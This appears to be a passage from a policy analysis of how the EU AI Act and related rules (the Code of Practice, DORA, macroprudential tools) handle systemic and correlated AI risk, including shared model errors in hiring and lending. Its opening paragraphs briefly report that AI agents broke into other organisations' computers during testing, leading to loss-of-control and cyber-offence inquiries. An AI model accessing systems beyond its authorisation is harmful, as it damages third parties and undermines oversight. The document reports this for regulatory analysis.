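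A formal case would raise doubts about whether the Act applies to the tests, because the Act exempts research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on incidents that happened during testing. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code is clearer than the Act, since both companies have committed to assessing systemic risks throughout development as well as after release. But the Code is voluntary, and a commitment under it does not determine what the Act covers.

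The Commission has begun with loss of control and cyber offence, the two specified systemic risks that the incidents fall under. This is a natural choice after agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and it does not show that the Commission considers other risks unimportant. The reported questions do not cover whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. The Commission could do more to find this out than any single provider, because the August requests show that it can question more than 30 companies at once.

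## Arguments for and against extending the legal meaning to correlated risk

The European Commission could find out how often different companies' models make the same mistakes, but under the current definition of systemic risk it would struggle to make any provider act on the results. Hacker and colleagues want the EU to change the definition. They distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

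| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations adopt one model, so one fault affects them all | A leading language model's bias distorts hiring and lending |
| Several models | Separate models fail in the same way or at the same time | Investors' models, trained on similar data, all sell in a crisis |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | Grok's sexual images spread on X |
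| Model and institution | An institution builds a model into important decisions | A police force relies on predictions that repeat old biases |

The first level differs from a severe model-level hazard because it depends on wide adoption. Hacker and colleagues accept that a model's help with a biological weapon can be a systemic risk, but this risk has no obvious place among their four levels. The scheme is strongest on correlated ecosystem risk, which its first two levels describe well and which the AI Act addresses least well.

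Under one proposed test, whether a risk is systemic depends on how much of a system it affects, whether it does collective harm beyond individual losses, whether the damage is hard to reverse, and whether it can spread unpredictably. Large-scale discrimination, false statements by chatbots and AI's contribution to climate change can all qualify. The test has no numerical thresholds, so two regulators could apply it to the same bias and disagree about whether the risk is systemic.

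### A wider definition with limited duties

Hacker and colleagues' main proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the question of which providers have to manage it, which the Act treats together. Their definition would no longer require a link to the most advanced models or an impact on the Union market. A risk would still need to threaten health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale.

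The law would then state separately which models the duties apply to. It could select them by training computation, benchmark results, release date or company size. Hacker and colleagues see good reasons to limit the duties, such as sparing small firms, giving companies a clear rule and concentrating enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. But they object to a definition that implies other models cannot cause systemic risk.

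Suppose a large laboratory's newest model and a small company's older one both reject the same qualified job applicants. At present, the laboratory can argue that the risk is not systemic because the older model poses it too. Under the proposal, that argument would fail and the laboratory would have to assess the risk. But the small company might still have no duties, and the laboratory would still lack the information needed to measure correlated failure because it would not know whom the other model rejects.

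### The complaint about financial stability

In *The European Union’s Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires (2024) make the narrower complaint that the AI Act leaves out systemic risk in finance. They examined the Commission's original proposal, which classed a system as high-risk according to its use and the harm it might do to individuals. The proposal covered credit-scoring programs because they might discriminate against borrowers, but it did not address what might happen to the financial system if many banks relied on similar programs.

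When updating the list of high-risk uses, the Commission could consider how many people a system might harm. Keller and colleagues argue that this criterion still misses losses that spread from one institution to others and shocks that hit many institutions because they use similar models. They also reject two possible excuses for the omission. They say existing financial rules did not fully cover the risk, since the European Systemic Risk Board had itself called for more work on it, and that financial stability is no less important than the risks the proposal did cover.

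Their chapter covers events only up to February 2023, ten months before negotiators added systemic risk to the Act, so it is not a criticism of Article 3(65). Much of the objection still applies, however. The article covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so a banking crisis caused by ordinary credit-scoring programs would fall outside it.

Keller and colleagues concede that the AI Act may be the wrong instrument for this risk. They also warn that uniform rules could encourage companies to build similar products with similar safety mechanisms, which would be a source of systemic risk. This is a serious concern for any proposal to regulate shared errors, because if every provider had to pass the same test, they might all tune their models to it, making the models more alike.

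### The case for keeping the focus on capabilities

Several writers see advantages in rules aimed at the most capable models. Kutterer points out that the duties fall on a few companies but benefit everyone who builds on their models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) contrasts the Act's high-risk category, which depends on particular uses, with systemic risk, which concerns capabilities that could have widespread effects before anyone deploys the model for a specific purpose. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) supports having both sets of rules because together they aim to prevent harm at both the model and application levels.

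These arguments support regulating capable models, which is compatible with regulating shared errors as well. A case against widening the definition must also give reasons to leave shared errors out of it. The version below is a reconstruction of the strongest form of that case and does not summarize any one author.

One argument against extending the legal meaning to correlated risk is that a single set of duties may not suit both problems. Some severe harms need only one model. If nine models refuse to help with a biological weapon and a tenth gives full instructions, the attacker will use the tenth, so a regulator has to check every model. With correlated failure, one better model can prevent the worst outcome, since a job applicant whom nine models wrongly reject can still get an interview through the tenth.

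Providers also have far more control over their own models than over the market. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model whose release could make it easier to develop biological weapons. It describes restricting access as a typical remedy, which the provider can do alone. No provider can decide which models its competitors release or which products employers buy. A duty to prevent correlated failure could therefore create a lot of paperwork without changing much.

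Finally, a broad definition could make the duties vague. Hacker and colleagues report that critics already find the Act's concept of systemic risk too broad to measure, and fear that it gives only an appearance of control. Adding correlated failure would raise questions about which models to compare and on which cases, and how much overlap to allow. A company that cannot tell what the law requires may spend less effort on the dangers it can reduce.

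The objection about control is the most persuasive. The objection about vagueness is weaker, because a regulator can count how often five models fail on the same cases, which is arguably easier than estimating the probability of a biological attack. The law must cover harms that need only one model, but that is no reason to exclude correlated risk.

The focus on capabilities also has problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, and calls for assessments that connect them to the setting in which people use a model. The current rules may even miss the kind of danger they are meant to address. The paper on ESM3 concludes that the systemic-risk duties do not seem to apply to the model, because the Act is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly.

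### Shared errors as a feature of advanced models

Correlated failure may fit within the existing definition. This is an inference from the Act's wording and from the experiments in which more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong. If high accuracy makes models fail together, correlated failure might be specific to the most advanced models.

Suppose two older models each reject 10% of good applicants, and 30% of the good applicants rejected by one are also rejected by the other. Then 3% of good applicants are rejected by both (0.1 × 0.3). Two newer models each reject only 5%, but 80% of the good applicants rejected by one are also rejected by the other, so 4% are rejected by both (0.05 × 0.8). Each new model rejects half as many good applicants as each old one, yet a good applicant is a third more likely to be rejected by both.

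If "specific" refers to the level of risk, correlated risk could meet the first condition of Article 3(65), because it is greater in the newer models. Widespread exclusion from jobs could have a significant impact on the Union market, and each model's errors would carry over to the products built on it.

The argument's weak point is its factual premise, since better models can agree more often when both are wrong and still share fewer errors in total. If the newer models' error rate fell below 3%, they could not both reject as many good applicants as the older pair did, even if their errors overlapped completely.

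Hacker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about discrimination for a different reason. They argue that it already counts as a systemic risk because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more, though they find mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased. They are more doubtful about false statements, which become less frequent as models improve. False statements could still qualify if advanced models make them more convincingly and people act on them more often.

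Even if a court accepted that correlated failure meets the definition, the duties would be hard to apply because each provider owes them for its own model. In the example, a provider can measure its own 5% error rate but not the 4% overlap, unless it also tests its competitor's model. Its compliance could also change when the competitor updates its model, even if the provider's own model stays the same.

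Deciding who should fix the problem would be no easier. Either provider could end the overlap by correcting its own mistakes on the shared cases, so each could say that the other should do it. A provider could also reduce the overlap by rejecting a different 5% of good applicants. Fewer people would then be rejected by both models, but the provider's model would be no more accurate, and the provider would have to justify the change to the people it now rejected.

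Even if the AI Office ran the comparison, someone would still have to decide how much each provider must improve. A market supervisor is the most natural body to examine a pattern across the market.

### Supervising suppliers that many banks share

In finance, the EU already has a law for this purpose, at least for technical failures. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and aims to keep financial firms working when their technology fails. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, the act treats any outside company that provides cloud computing, software, data analytics or network infrastructure as a technology supplier. The EU directly oversees only the suppliers that the authorities designate as critical.

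Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, used these registers to designate the first critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Each of these suppliers has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer.

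The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud companies, data-centre operators, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. The authorities considered each supplier's importance to the system, how easily customers could replace it and how concentrated the market was, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. These resemble the Basel Committee's criteria for important banks, and they address common exposure directly. Under them, a supplier can be critical without advanced capabilities.

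Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not, as První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií* (2026) notes. This may change, because officials at a meeting in Paris in December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

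There is good evidence that shared suppliers matter. The first annual report under DORA found that outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In France, a central bank official said that 60% of serious incidents were connected directly or indirectly with outside suppliers, according to První zprávy. These figures cover technology in general, so they do not show how many failures involved AI.

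Cecchetti and colleagues are sceptical that DORA is useful here. They write that it applies to critical suppliers only for cloud services, which seems too narrow given the range of companies on the list. Their stronger objection is that DORA aims at resilience and does not address the systemic risks that suppliers create. An AI service could run without interruption and recover quickly from attacks while misjudging the same borrowers at 50 banks.

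Supervisors may also have limited power over foreign companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could remain weak even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Supervisors would have the same difficulty overseeing American AI developers.

### Making the financial system sturdier

Macroprudential authorities have even less power over AI developers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore look mainly at what the authorities can require of banks and markets.

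Regulators could raise capital requirements so that banks can absorb losses from more frequent cyberattacks and other operational failures. They could also demand extra capital from a bank that used AI carelessly. Higher liquidity requirements would help if AI made customers withdraw deposits faster. In markets, authorities could use circuit breakers more often, which stop trading when a price moves past a set limit. The pause would give people time to find out whether many trading programs were selling because of the same error.

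A major advantage of these measures is that nobody has to predict which model will fail, because capital absorbs a loss whatever its cause. But they would do little outside finance. A hospital cannot hold a reserve that makes up for a missed diagnosis, and nobody can pause the labour market while employers check their screening tools.

Other proposals in the report concern incentives. Authorities could require AI providers to bear part of the losses their products cause, and financial firms to show that they understand the AI they use. Cecchetti and colleagues add that the law would first have to clarify who is responsible for harm. This would be especially hard for correlated failures, because each provider could blame the others.

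They conclude that existing tools, once adjusted, are probably enough to keep the financial system resilient, but they also write that concentrated suppliers and uniform models may require fundamental changes to the current framework. These statements are compatible if the first is about surviving a shock and the second is about preventing one. For example, better-capitalised banks could survive a shared error that still denied loans to thousands of creditworthy borrowers.

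### Registers, joint tests and rules on diversity

DORA's registers could be a starting point for a wider record of which organisations depend on which models. Since firms may not know which models their software contains, suppliers would have to disclose them and report any changes. Limiting the record to hospitals, banks, large employers and public authorities would reduce its cost and still cover many of the most serious dependencies.

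A regulator could use the register to choose which systems to test together. It would give them the same cases, with the instructions and settings that organisations use, and count the cases that all of them fail. Keller and colleagues suggest that regulators could learn from EU rules on algorithmic trading, which already require stress tests. Those tests would need adapting, because a trading program can pass its own test and still make the same mistake as other programs.

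A fairly small joint test can detect a serious problem. In the earlier example, five tools each fail on 10% of cases. If their failures were partly dependent and all five failed together on about one case in 100, a test of 300 cases would have a 95% chance of finding at least one joint failure, compared with 0.3% if their failures were independent. To study small groups of people, the regulator would need far more cases, with a reliable answer for each. It should also keep the cases secret, or providers could correct their mistakes on those cases without improving much elsewhere.

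Rules on diversity would go further by requiring organisations to use more than one supplier. Finance already faces pressure to do this. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that regulators and risk managers see dependence on a few technology companies as a barrier to resilience. Using a second supplier has a clear benefit for outages. If two suppliers are each offline 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are offline at the same time only 0.01% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers are two AI companies that rent computers from the same cloud provider.

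A second supplier offers much less protection against errors of judgement. If two models each fail on 10% of cases and their failures have a correlation of r, both fail with probability:

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

If two models each fail on 10% of cases, they fail together on 1% of cases when the correlation between their failures is 0, and on 5.5% when it is 0.5. Replacing one of two identical models with a different model whose correlation is 0.5 therefore removes a little less than half of the joint failures. The study of Fermi estimates found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models, though for numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no decisions.

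A rule based only on the number of suppliers could also push organisations towards less accurate models. In the simulated job market, firms made the best choices when they used five of the most recent models, even though these agreed with each other more than a random mix did. A regulator would do better to limit measured joint failures in important uses and let organisations decide how to meet the limit. They could use a different model, have a person review difficult cases, or give rejected people a second assessment.

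Joint tests seem the most useful of these remedies because they measure correlated failure directly. A register makes them easier to organise, and their results would show whether a diversity rule was worthwhile. These remedies do not depend on calling correlated failure a "systemic risk" under the AI Act, but a legal duty would help regulators get access to the models and the decisions.

### Definitions outside the AI Act

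*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, South Korea and the UK, none of which is home to a developer of the most advanced models. Schwab and colleagues needed a definition of systemic risk that would work beyond the EU, and they started with the one used by the Bank for International Settlements. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy.

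Under their own test, a rule deals with systemic risk if it concerns either the disruption of a sector or a hazard that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident. The first condition could cover many banks that fail because they share a model, and the second could cover a weapon made with the help of one model. Neither condition requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models.

Risks from market concentration or dependence on a few providers also count as systemic, but only if they could impair all or part of a sector, they come from general-purpose AI rather than from the market in general, and the rule directs an identified body to assess them. The last condition matters most for correlated failure, because the rule can then assign the assessment to an authority that can see the whole market.

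This method sorts laws and does not bind any of the jurisdictions. Their own rules also differ from the EU's. South Korea has binding duties to assess AI risks, but Schwab and colleagues found that its framework law covers financial stability, critical infrastructure, public health and fundamental rights without naming catastrophic risks such as weapons. The UK's competition authority has committed to monitoring partnerships between companies in the foundation model market.

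Such alternatives are still rare and often weak. Only 22% of the provisions across the four areas of regulation in the survey were in binding law. Public authorities bore 46% of the duties to assess systemic risk, but only two provisions had them monitor the market rather than the models. Both came from the UK competition authority. Its monitoring could show which companies are becoming dependent on one another, but it would also have to test the models to learn whether those of two unconnected companies reject the same people.
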